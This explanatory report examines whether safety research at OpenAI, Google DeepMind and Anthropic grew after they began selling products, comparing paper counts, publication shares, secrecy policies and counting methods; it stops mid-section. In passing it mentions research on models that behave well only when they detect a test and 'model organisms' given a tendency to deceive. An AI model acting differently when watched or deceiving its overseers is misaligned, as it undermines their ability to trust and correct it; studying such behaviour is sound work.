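# Measuring whether safety research at frontier AI labs grew or shrank after commercialization

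## What would it mean for a lab's safety research to grow or shrink?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude). Concern about large-scale harm from AI was an important motive in the founding of all three (Delaney, Guest and Williams, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, 2024), and each employs researchers to prevent such harm. Each now also sells AI products to very large numbers of people. People disagree about whether the labs' safety research grew or shrank as they commercialized, and whether selling products was the reason.

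When OpenAI launched its first product, it said one reason was that the income would pay for research, safety and policy work (OpenAI, 2020). But Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that, as the labs race to sell, business incentives increasingly decide what they study. A change in the labs' safety effort also changes the wider field, because in the same study the safety and reliability papers of each of the three labs had far more citations than those of any of the six American universities compared.

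### How the labs came to sell products

Commercialization is a lab's shift from relying on donors or a parent company for research funding to relying on product sales and investment. OpenAI made this shift in stages over about ten years.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its backers, who included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Amazon Web Services, committed $1 billion. OpenAI (2015) expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the first few years. Its founders argued that researchers without financial obligations could better focus on doing good.

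By March 2019, the cost of computing power had changed OpenAI's plan. It expected to need billions of dollars, so it set up OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company that could take investors' money while the nonprofit kept control (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI still described its work as new technology and "not commercial products". Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. In announcing the deal, OpenAI (2019) conceded that a product would be the most obvious way to cover costs but said it would mean a change of focus, so the company planned to license some of its technology instead.

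Less than a year later, in June 2020, OpenAI opened a private trial of its API (application programming interface), a service that let other companies' software send text to its GPT-3 language models and get text back. That September, OpenAI (2020) called the API its first commercial product and also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft. ChatGPT followed on November 30, 2022, according to the date on a post by Altman in The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. OpenAI (2022) first released the chatbot as a free research preview to collect feedback from users.

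The latest step came in October 2025, when the chair of OpenAI's board announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the for-profit company had become a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission and weigh interests other than its shareholders'. Investors now hold ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the change took effect the nonprofit held 26% of the company, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held the rest. The nonprofit still appoints the company's directors.

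DeepMind's path was different because it had a parent company. It started in Britain in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014 for an undisclosed price that press reports put at $400 million to $500 million, according to the AFP story *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). The purchase itself was not commercialization in the sense above, since a rich parent can pay for research for years without asking for a product. A better candidate for the start of commercialization is April 20, 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. In a message published by Google DeepMind (2023), chief executive Demis Hassabis told staff that the new unit's task was to create both "breakthroughs and products".

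Anthropic has hardly any pre-commercial period to use as a baseline. It dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. In May of that year, it announced $124 million from investors, described itself as a safety and research company, and expected to focus on research at first (Anthropic, 2021). A later round raised $580 million. In March 2023, Anthropic released two versions of its assistant to customers, after some months of closed trials with firms such as Notion and Quora (*Introducing Claude*, 2023). That leaves about two years without a product on general sale, and private investors funded the research throughout.

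A claim that safety research rose or fell "after commercialization" means little without a specific start date. For OpenAI, a reader could reasonably choose 2019, which makes GPT-3 the work of a commercial company, or the release of ChatGPT, which puts GPT-3 in the research era.

### Which research counts

"Safety" covers two rather different bodies of work. Delaney and colleagues used the narrow sense, counting only technical research toward AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks of misuse or accident. Misuse would include a person getting a model's help with a weapon, and an accident might involve misaligned AI, which pursues something its developer did not intend. The definition leaves out research on fixing systems already in use and technical work in support of regulation.

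Strauss and colleagues used a much broader definition. They included technical and policy research done before or after a product's release, as long as it identifies or reduces harms or makes models more reliable. This definition covers everything in the narrow one, such as a study of whether a model behaves well only when it detects a test. It also adds work on bias, privacy, false answers and other problems that users encounter, such as a study of whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to some patients than to others.

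The narrow count came to 80 papers from the three labs between January 2022 and July 2024. The broad count came to 383 papers from five companies, the same three plus Meta and Microsoft, between January 2020 and March 2025. The longer period and the two extra companies explain part of that gap, so the ratio doesn't measure the difference between the definitions alone. The choice of definition can change the direction of a trend. If a lab moves ten researchers from bias to the study of deceptive models, its safety research grows under the narrow definition but stays the same size under the broad one.

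The line between safety research and capabilities research, which is work meant to make models more able or more useful, is harder to draw. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows why. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and somebody has to write the formula for the reward. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint paper from OpenAI and DeepMind, gives the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. A rough formula will often reward behavior that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

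Their solution was to have a person watch two video clips of the program's behavior, each a second or two long, and pick the better one. A second program learned from many of these choices to predict how much people would like a given behavior. The first program was then trained to score well on those predictions, while people kept judging new clips. The researchers saw no clear way to write a reward for a backflip by hand, but after about an hour of human judgments, a simulated robot could do one.

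In their introduction, Christiano and colleagues connected this work to worries about misalignment and also wrote that it could widen the range of tasks to which reinforcement learning applies. The method serves both purposes because it doesn't specify what the judges should prefer. The model becomes safer if they favor answers that refuse to help with a crime, and a better product if they favor clear and relevant answers. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way, with people ranking several candidate answers, and credited the technique with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful output. Delaney and colleagues observe that it also makes models more likely to respond helpfully, and they accept that there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research.

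Safety researchers disagree about whether RLHF did more good than harm. Critics argue that it removed an obstacle to selling language models and so drew money into the race to build stronger ones. Defenders reply that someone would have developed it soon anyway, and that harder alignment problems are difficult to study until a basic method works. Part of the disagreement is over the factual question of how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF and how much came from its free, publicly available chat interface.

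The number of safety papers depends heavily on where one draws the line between safety research and product development, and no rule can settle that judgment. Delaney and colleagues placed 31 of their 80 papers in a category called "enhancing human feedback", which covers RLHF and its successors. A strict reader who regards all of that as product development would count only 49 safety papers. That count is surely too low, since few of the 31 are likely to be pure product work.

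### Level, share and adequacy

Even with a fixed definition of safety research, "grow" has more than one meaning. Consider a hypothetical lab with 300 employees, 30 of whom work on safety. Some years later, after its products have succeeded, it has 3,000 employees, 90 of whom work on safety. A fast-growing company could easily follow this pattern. The level of safety research, meaning its absolute amount, has tripled, while its share, meaning that amount divided by a total, has fallen from 10% to 3%. The lab and its critics could therefore disagree about whether safety research grew while both citing accurate figures.

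The change in the share is the growth of the safety staff divided by the growth of the whole staff:

new share ÷ old share = (90 ÷ 30) ÷ (3,000 ÷ 300) = 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3

So the share falls whenever the company grows faster than its safety teams, even if those teams are growing too. To stay at 10%, this lab would have needed 300 safety researchers.

Safety's share also depends on which employees are counted in the total. A company with customers needs more salespeople, lawyers and support staff than a research nonprofit does. Suppose researchers and engineers made up 250 of the original 300 employees and 1,000 of the later 3,000. Safety's share of the technical staff then fell from 12% to 9%, a much smaller decline than in its share of all employees. The share of technical staff is the better measure of how a lab divides its scientific talent.

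Whether someone cares more about the level or the share of safety research depends on how they think that research works. If its findings are useful to everyone, and ninety people can find out more than thirty, the level matters more. The case for using the share is stronger if capabilities progress keeps creating new problems for safety researchers to solve, because a lab that multiplies its capabilities staff by ten and its safety staff by three may be creating problems faster than it solves them.

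That last worry raises the separate question of adequacy, which is whether the research has kept pace with the risk. Neither the level nor the share of safety research is enough to determine this. Suppose the lab's early models wrote clumsy paragraphs for a few hundred testers, and its later ones operate computers unattended for millions of customers. Ninety researchers could then be further behind the risk than thirty were, or further ahead if better tools let each of them do more or the danger turned out smaller than people had feared. There is no common unit for measuring risk and research, so adequacy remains a matter of expert judgment.

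One such judgment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine AI companies against absolute standards. "Existential safety", which covers a company's plans and research for preventing the very worst outcomes, was the weakest of six areas for Anthropic and OpenAI, which each received a D+, and for Google DeepMind, which received a D. Technical safety research was only one of four things that went into this grade, and the experts chose their own weights, so the grades are informed opinions rather than measurements. Because the standards are absolute, a lab could also double its safety research every year and still earn a D.

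### What outsiders can count

To determine the level and the share, an outsider would need each lab's own figures for its safety effort, using one definition, for every year. No lab publishes such a series, and the information labs do release is occasional and hard to compare. In March 2019, for example, OpenAI reported about 100 employees across capabilities, safety and policy, without giving the number in each. Because public documents leave such gaps, the Future of Life Institute sends companies a questionnaire that includes questions about their safety teams. All three labs answered the latest one, but survey answers don't provide a consistent record of effort.

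Researchers therefore work with proxies, which are countable things that stand in for a quantity they cannot see, much as a doctor may use a child's height as a rough guide to nutrition. A proxy is reliable only as long as its relation to the hidden quantity stays the same. Papers are the obvious proxy for research, but a lab's publication rate, the fraction of its research that it makes public, can change. If a lab doubles its safety research and halves its publication rate, the number of papers stays the same. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons why a lab might not publish its research: rivals could use it to improve their own models, foreign governments could learn from it, or the researchers may not want the trouble of writing a paper.

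Staff numbers avoid that problem, but someone has to decide whether an engineer who spends half the week on safety counts as a safety researcher. The usual solution is to count full-time equivalents (FTE), so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. Computing power matters because many experiments on large models are impossible without it, but a lab's promises of computing power are easier to find than records of its use. Spending would allow comparison across all kinds of effort if the labs broke it down. Research topics show where the effort goes but are a poor guide to its size.

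Pledges and speeches are a poor substitute for any of these measures. The Future of Life Institute found that leaders' reassuring public messages diverged from commercial conduct at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and it judged stated commitments an unreliable proxy for what companies do. Counts of papers and people are also flawed, but in different ways. A lab that becomes more secretive will publish less, though it may not employ fewer safety researchers. Renaming teams will change a lab's head count without affecting its papers. When several proxies move together, the most likely explanation is a change in the research itself. Papers offer the longest public record of these proxies because each is dated and usually lists its authors' employers.

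## Do the labs publish more safety papers than they did?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together published 22 safety papers in 2023 and 38 in 2025, according to the longest-running count. Zach Stein-Perlman started the count for AI Lab Watch, his website assessing what frontier labs do to avert catastrophic risks. His part covers papers up to July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute has extended it to May 31, 2026, for its AI Safety Index. The increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain because corrections to the list have changed the totals even for past years.

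### What the count includes

The list is meant for safety research in the narrow sense, which is research that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. It includes mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which computations inside a model produce its behavior, and scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check. It also includes unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, and tests for dangerous abilities. Studies of "model organisms" count as well. These are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a tendency to deceive, so that they can study it. Code, data and model weights can also count, though labs almost always release them with a paper.

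The list leaves out capabilities research. Unlike Strauss and colleagues' count, it also leaves out papers on hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. Model cards, the documents that labs publish when they release a model, are excluded too. Excluding them can distort a trend, because a lab may report in a model card what it would once have put in a paper. OpenAI told the Institute, for example, that its model cards now include tests of how well a model's written reasoning can be monitored.

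### The yearly figures

These counts are from the Summer 2026 edition of the index. The last column is the count for the first five months of 2026, multiplied by 12/5 to give a yearly rate.

| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–May 2026 | 2026 as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 19 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 12 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 17 |
| Three labs together | 22 | 34 | 38 | 20 | 48 |
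| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

The three-lab total rose by 55% in 2024 and by 12% in 2025, but the trends differed by lab. Anthropic's output nearly tripled in two years. OpenAI's rose from 2 papers to 12 and then fell to 9, while Google DeepMind's fell by two papers each year. All of the growth in 2025 came from Anthropic, which published nine more papers than in 2024, while the other two labs together published five fewer. With Meta included, there was no growth in 2025, since the four companies had 39 papers in both 2024 and 2025.

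Among the other companies in the index, Alibaba has four papers on the list in total, and xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have none. People connected with a company that has none may still do safety research. The Future of Life Institute noted in its Summer 2025 edition that xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, publishes safety research but not formally for xAI.

If the labs kept up their pace of the first five months of 2026, they would finish the year with 48 papers, 26% more than the 38 in 2025. The growth would be split differently among the labs than before, with Anthropic level, OpenAI up by three and Google DeepMind close to double. This projection is fragile because each extra paper in the five months adds 2.4 to the yearly figure, and papers don't arrive evenly, partly because many researchers work to conference deadlines. Even if the underlying rate were steady, 20 papers in five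 months would be compatible with about 29 to 74 a year (a 95% range, treating papers as independent random arrivals). That range includes the 2025 total.

An earlier edition of Stein-Perlman's list allows a rough test of this kind of projection. By mid-June 2025, it had 9 papers from Anthropic, 3 from OpenAI and 4 from Google DeepMind for that year. Scaling those five and a half months up to twelve gives about 20, 7 and 9. The 2026 edition has 20, 9 and 9 for all of 2025. The projection was close, but this is only one test, and later additions to the first half of the year may have improved the match.

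### How far corrections move the figures

The figures for 2023 and 2024 in the Institute's Summer 2025 edition match the ones published a year later only for Google DeepMind, even though both years were over when the Summer 2025 edition came out.

| Lab | 2023, as of summer 2025 | 2023, as of summer 2026 | 2024, as of summer 2025 | 2024, as of summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 | 7 | 11 | 11 |
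| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| Three labs together | 27 | 22 | 29 | 34 |

Both editions have 56 papers for the two years combined, but the older one shows output rising by 7% in 2024, while the newer one shows a 55% rise. Anthropic's output fell slightly in the older edition and grew by more than half in the newer one. The written definition of safety research was practically identical in both, so the difference must come from decisions about individual papers, such as whether a paper qualifies or which year it belongs to.

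In an edition in between, which covered papers up to November 8, 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave totals since 2023 of 34 for Anthropic, 19 for OpenAI, 30 for Google DeepMind and 6 for Meta. The yearly figures below these totals aren't usable. They don't add up to the totals, and appear to be the summer edition's numbers left in the old column order, which puts OpenAI's papers under xAI.

The totals help show how complete the recent figures are. They come to 83 for the three labs, and the 2026 edition has 94 up to the end of 2025. Publishing 11 papers in under eight weeks would be about twice the labs' usual pace that year, so some of the 11 were probably older papers the compilers found late. The figure of 20 for early 2026 may rise for the same reason.

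Stein-Perlman warned about most of this himself. In the post introducing the list, *List of AI safety papers from companies 2023 2024*, he called the spreadsheet "currently unreliable" and said his choices about what to include were somewhat inconsistent. He had started partly from the list by Delaney and colleagues, but chose more strictly and concentrated on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. He chose the papers until July 2025, and the Institute's staff have chosen them since then, so the change of compiler could explain part of any difference between early and late years.

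Joint work with outsiders is a larger gap. Stein-Perlman mostly ignored papers that a lab wrote with external researchers, a practice he called "pretty bad". This left out work from MATS, a program that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, many of them at the labs. The Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI supplied one MATS mentor in summer 2025. A year later, the Institute listed a large group of MATS mentors run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI. If the Institute has kept to Stein-Perlman's practice, the count misses a kind of research that seems to have grown, and so understates the growth in research the labs contribute to.

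Stein-Perlman had also hoped to have safety researchers score every paper, to compare quality as well as quantity. He gave up because he expected too few people to agree. As a result, a paper that opens a new line of research counts the same as a minor follow-up. He thought a smaller lab deserved more credit for the same number of papers, but he found the labs' size too hard to measure, so the list doesn't adjust for it. The lack of adjustment affects comparisons over time as well as between labs.

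Some of the variation between years comes from chance, since a project may happen to finish in December or in January. For counts like these, chance typically produces a gap between two years of about the square root of their sum. For the 22 papers in 2023 and 38 in 2025, that is roughly 8. The actual gap is 16, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But with the older figure of 27 for 2023, the gap shrinks to 11, which chance could fairly easily produce. The rise from 34 to 38 is easily small enough to be chance, and the figures don't support a claim about any one year's growth. It is reasonable to conclude that the labs' yearly output of narrow safety papers rose by roughly 40% to 70% between 2023 and 2025, with most of the net increase at Anthropic.

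### A series that starts too late

Even if this list were perfectly accurate, it couldn't show how commercialization affected the labs' research. It begins in January 2023, two and a half years after OpenAI opened its API and a month after it released ChatGPT, so it has no data from before OpenAI commercialized. Anthropic started selling Claude in March 2023 and Google merged its two AI research groups in April, so the list covers only a few months before those events, and the first yearly total counts those months together with later ones.

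A paper takes months to write, so some of those published in 2023 began as projects before ChatGPT. That year might therefore serve as a rough baseline for output, but it can't show how fast output was already growing. Between 2023 and 2025, the three labs' annual output rose by an average of eight papers a year. If it had been rising by eight a year since 2020, commercialization had no visible effect. If it had been flat until 2022, growth sped up, and if it had been rising by fifteen a year, growth slowed down. The list is compatible with all three histories. Strauss and colleagues' data begin in January 2020, but they use the broad definition and so can't be joined to this series.

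### Safety's share of what the labs publish

The Institute's count shows how much safety research the labs published but not how much research they published in total, so it can't be used to calculate safety's share. Lennart Finke tried to measure that share in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026), starting from the view that it ought to be very high.

Finke wrote a program to collect the title and date of every item on OpenAI's blog, Anthropic's blog and Google DeepMind's index of publications. It collected 59 OpenAI posts going back to 2016, 86 Anthropic posts going back to 2021, and 233 Google DeepMind papers going back only to 2023. He then used one of Google's Gemini language models to estimate, from each title, the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. He rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no, so a title with a 55%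 chance of being about safety counted as much as one with a 99% chance.

Finally, Finke estimated how the probability that a published item was about safety changed over time, fitting a line of connected straight segments to each company's data. Anthropic's share of safety items fell, which he called a "very robust downwards trend" and the biggest surprise in the data. OpenAI's share rose, and Google DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly. He concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it level with OpenAI.

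Unlike the Institute's count, the OpenAI series includes several years from before the company sold anything. But it has only 59 posts over ten years, or about six a year, so reclassifying one post would change a typical year's share by about 17 percentage points. The data could still show a rise over the whole decade, though it would take far more posts to work out whether that rise began with the 2019 restructuring, the API or ChatGPT.

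Titles are also weak evidence of what a paper is about. Nothing in the title of the 2017 RLHF paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, suggests a concern with safety. A classifier given only that title can't label the paper reliably, and its label may depend on how well known the paper has since become.

Finke acknowledged the study's weaknesses. A lab's blog includes only what the lab thinks is worth showing the public, while an index of papers includes much more routine work, so the level of Google DeepMind's share isn't comparable with OpenAI's or Anthropic's. He thought DeepMind's share was probably closer to the real division of researchers' time. OpenAI also seemed to set a higher bar for a blog post than Anthropic did. Even the 90% confidence intervals for the companies overlapped or nearly did, which weakens any ranking of them. In the version he posted on LessWrong,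 a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, he described the study as an accurate measurement of something with a dubious connection to the real quantity of interest. He suggested that a better study would use preprints (papers released before formal review) and weight each by its number of authors, as a rough guide to effort.

### What readers objected to

One commenter on LessWrong pointed out that Finke's program had collected items only from Anthropic's main research page, so it missed the many posts that appear only on the alignment researchers' own blog. This omission is directly relevant to the main result. Finke accepted the point, said he would probably have to make a second version that included the blog, and published the model's classification of each title so that others could check it.

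Omitting the alignment blog probably biases the trend downward. The posts from it that the Future of Life Institute cites date from 2024 and 2025. If the blog has little from earlier years, the omitted safety posts come almost entirely from the end of the period, which would make Anthropic's safety share appear to fall even if it had been constant. Finke had already suggested that the share might also appear to fall because the people building products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had more to announce, while safety's share of research stayed the same.

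A second commenter objected to the totals. Google DeepMind does a great deal of scientific research unrelated to its Gemini models, and it can publish that work freely. It all counts as non-safety research, so safety looks like a smaller share of the company's output than it would at a lab that builds only language models. The commenter thought that the important figure was the share of work on frontier language models that goes to safety, and that no one can calculate it from public data because the labs publish so little of their work on making those models more capable.

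Finke asked whether filtering out the unrelated science would solve the problem. He had never worked at a lab, but he expected successful results to be published after about six months. The commenter answered that they rarely are, and that calculating the figure would require private data. If so, this is a more serious problem than the missing blog, because a second version of the study could add the blog but not the unpublished research. The published share would then overstate safety's real share of the work on language models, by an amount that could change from year to year.

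Another reader thought that none of this mattered because no lab was doing safety work that could prevent a catastrophe. The reader argued that the world would be slightly safer if the labs had no safety teams, because campaigners would find it easier to get the labs shut down. This objection is about whether the research is useful and doesn't address how much of it there is.

### Why Anthropic's count rose while its share fell

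Anthropic has the largest increase of any lab in the Institute's figures but is the one in decline in Finke's. These findings can both be right. Anthropic's safety papers grew by a factor of 2.9 between 2023 and 2025 (from 7 to 20), so their share of its publications would fall if its total output grew by more than that.

Suppose Anthropic published 10 items in 2023 and 40 in 2025, and that its safety items were the 7 and 20 papers on the Institute's list. Its safety output would nearly triple, but its safety share would fall from 70% to 50%. Anthropic had just begun selling its first product in 2023 and had several by 2025, so its other publications could easily have grown from 3 to 20. Adding 10 missing alignment posts to both the safety count and the total for 2025 would raise that year's share to 60%, and it would take 27 to bring it back to 70%.

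The two findings are arithmetically compatible, but that doesn't confirm either one. The rise in Anthropic's count depends partly on the correction that cut its 2023 figure from 12 to 7, and the fall in its share depends partly on a blog that Finke's program missed. The two sources also classify research differently. The Institute's compilers look for work relevant to extreme risks, whereas Finke used a language model to classify work as "safety" from its title, which might well have included work on bias or privacy.

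Google DeepMind shows the opposite mismatch. Its count of safety papers fell from 13 to 9 between 2023 and 2025, while their share of its output seemed to rise slightly. If both studies counted the same papers, the lab's total output must have shrunk by more than 30%. It is at least as likely that the studies defined safety differently, since the language model may have labeled as safety some papers that the Institute's list leaves out. The slight rise may also be noise.

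## Why can paper counts mislead?

Outsiders can count only the research that a lab releases. For any kind of research,

published papers = research done × publication rate

so the number of papers follows the amount of research only while the publication rate stays the same. The three labs' count of safety papers rose by 73% between 2023 and 2025. If the labs published 80% of their safety work in 2023 and 60% in 2025, the research itself grew by 130%. If they went from publishing 50% to publishing 86%, it barely grew at all.

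Safety's share of published papers is easier to distort than a count of safety papers, because it depends on how much a lab publishes of both its safety and its capabilities research. If a lab kept publishing most of its safety work but became secretive about its capabilities work, safety's share of its papers would rise even if the mix of research inside the lab stayed the same.

| | Safety projects | Capabilities projects | Safety's share |
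|---|---|---|---|
| Early, all projects | 10 | 100 | 9.1% |
| Early, published | 8 (80%) | 60 (60%) | 11.8% |
| Later, all projects | 15 | 200 | 7.0% |
| Later, published | 12 (80%) | 20 (10%) | 37.5% |

Safety's true share fell by about a quarter, while its published share more than tripled. The reason is easier to see with ratios:

published safety ÷ published capabilities = (safety done ÷ capabilities done) × (safety rate ÷ capabilities rate)

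The ratio of safety to capabilities research fell from 0.10 to 0.075. But the ratio of safety to capabilities papers rose, because the lab's publication rate for safety work went from 1.33 times its rate for capabilities work to 8 times, a sixfold increase that outweighed the fall. The number of safety papers still tracks safety research accurately here. Both rose by 50%, because the lab kept publishing 80% of its safety work.

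Growing secrecy about capabilities could by itself produce a rising safety share like the one Finke found at OpenAI. It can't explain the falling share he found at Anthropic, because it would have pushed that share up.

### How the labs' publication policies changed

Soon after ChatGPT's release, top AI companies began asking employees to keep their results secret, and in some cases to stop publishing papers, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*. Strauss and colleagues also thought the companies were keeping more of their findings internal, and cited a fall in the companies' published papers.

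Google DeepMind is the best-documented case. In April 2025, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris of the Financial Times reported that the lab had made it harder to publish research. They cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers about generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One current researcher couldn't imagine the lab releasing the transformer papers today. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI then built on it.

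An embargo delays papers but doesn't permanently remove them from the count. If a lab finishes 12 papers a year at a steady pace and starts holding each one for six months, it publishes 6 in the first year and 12 a year after that. Stricter vetting can lower the count permanently, but nobody outside Google knows how many papers the vetting stopped.

The embargo seems aimed mainly at capabilities research, but it may have affected safety research too. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke mentioned that safety researchers he knows at DeepMind seemed to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish. This account is secondhand, but if it is right, some of the fall in DeepMind's safety papers reflects publication rules rather than a decline in safety research.

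A paper count doesn't measure how much each paper discloses. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the size, hardware, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Each adds one to the count, although a reader could learn far more about how to build the model from the earlier one. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the whole industry was withholding key information by the end of 2025.

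A lab can become more open about one subject while it becomes more secretive about another. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish about their models because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). If they get that control, the labs' policies will also affect counts of independent research. But in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of the company's internal measures of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It was the first time OpenAI had done so, according to the Chinese financial news outlet 第一财经, in *模型太强而不敢发布"？* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, presents publishing such measures as a way to coordinate a slowdown in AI development.

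### Why labs withhold safety research

Delaney and colleagues give several reasons for keeping safety work private, of which security depends most on the topic. They see little problem with publishing mechanistic interpretability research. Some work on robustness, which includes making models resist deliberate attacks, is safer to keep private because attackers could use it to defeat the defenses.

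A change of topic can look like a change in effort if a lab publishes some kinds of research more often than others. Suppose a lab publishes 90% of its interpretability projects and 30% of its projects on defenses. If it moves a team from interpretability to defenses and the team completes as many projects as before, the team's published output falls by two-thirds.

Competition matters most for research that makes models both safer and more useful, because rivals can copy it. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, compares AI companies, which gain little from disclosure, with drug companies, which can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, adds that Google patented parts of the transformer but nobody pays Google for them. Both comments appear in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026).

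Labs may also hide results that make their products look bad. Researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Strauss and colleagues warn that labs have an economic incentive not to publicize findings that could hurt sales or invite regulation. They add that universities working with a lab often need its approval to publish.

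Labs also have incentives to publish safety research. Doing so can earn a company a reputation for safety, which Delaney and colleagues expect to help it attract staff and customers. One of the LessWrong commenters who told Finke that labs rarely share their frontier capabilities work also thought many labs were still good about publishing commercially useful safety work. Labs probably publish a larger fraction of their safety research than of their capabilities research, as in the worked example, but nobody outside the labs has measured either fraction.

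### What counts as one paper

Even if a lab published everything, its papers would represent different amounts of work. Two people might write one in six weeks, while thirty might spend a year on another. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, note that publication counts mostly measure participation in research, not its impact. The usual remedy is to weight papers by citations, but citations measure influence rather than effort, and they take years to build up, so the most recent papers would look unimportant whatever their quality.

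Much of the labs' research never becomes a conventional paper. A team led by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis searched for papers from 317 AI companies that had at some point been privately owned and worth more than $1 billion. The team counted journal articles, conference papers and preprints with a company researcher as first or corresponding author. More than half of the companies had none. 许 reports that only eight people at OpenAI, which has about 4,500 employees, had five or more such papers. The team didn't track blog posts or technical reports, which many companies prefer because peer review can take months or years, so the count doesn't show how many productive researchers OpenAI has.

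Safety research has also moved to alignment blogs and to model cards, which some labs call system cards. Strauss and colleagues counted research posts on Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but excluded system cards. They had to collect Anthropic's work from its website because OpenAlex, the free database of research papers they used, contained no papers from Anthropic. A count based on OpenAlex alone would have missed all of Anthropic's research.

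### Who gets the credit for joint work

Many papers have authors from several institutions, so a lab's total can depend on how a study divides credit. Strauss and colleagues use fractional authorship, which credits each institution according to its share of a paper's authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half a paper.

If a paper has six authors, including two at Anthropic and a university student who is first author, Anthropic's share depends on the counting rule. Anthropic gets one paper if any Anthropic author is enough, and a third of a paper under fractional authorship. Delaney and colleagues would credit Anthropic only if it had published the paper on its own website, because they otherwise required the first author to work at the lab.

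In the data from Strauss and colleagues, counting by fractional authorship reduces the universities' general AI papers from 6,104 to 3,578 (a 41% drop) and the companies' from 2,157 to 1,527 (a 29% drop). The counting method can also change a trend. If a lab starts supervising many outside students, its count of papers with any lab author will rise quickly, its fractional count will rise slowly, and its count of first-authored papers may not rise at all.

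Fractional authorship doesn't adjust for the size of a project, so a paper by thirty Anthropic employees counts the same as a paper by two. It also treats all authors as equal, so a mentor who gave an hour a week gets as much credit as the student who ran the experiments.

### Errors in sorting papers

Strauss and colleagues used o3-mini, an OpenAI language model, to help decide which papers were about safety and reliability. Even a fairly accurate classifier can distort a share when safety papers are rare. The measured share is

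measured share = (detection rate × true share) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true share))

Suppose a classifier recognizes 90% of safety papers but also labels 5% of other papers as safety. If the true share is 10%, it labels 13.5% of papers as safety, and a third of those are mistakes. If the true share then doubles to 20%, the measured share rises only to 22%, so the growth looks smaller than it was.

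An error rate that changes over time is worse than a constant one, because it can produce a trend where none exists. As safety became a popular topic, more capabilities papers may have mentioned it in their abstracts. If that raised the share of non-safety papers wrongly counted as safety from 5% to 10%, the reported safety share would rise from 13.5% to 18% while the true share stayed at 10%.

Simpler methods also miss papers. Delaney and colleagues searched for preprints with safety terms in their titles, then reviewed the results by hand. The review could remove irrelevant papers but couldn't recover relevant ones that the search had missed. A bug in their code also dropped some relevant papers from the first version, and they issued a corrected version in September 2024.

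### Cheaper papers

AI tools have made papers quicker to write. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of AI-assisted writing in the abstracts of 1.2 million papers on arXiv, the website where most AI researchers post their preprints. After authors began using language models, their monthly output rose by 36.2% relative to similar authors who didn't.

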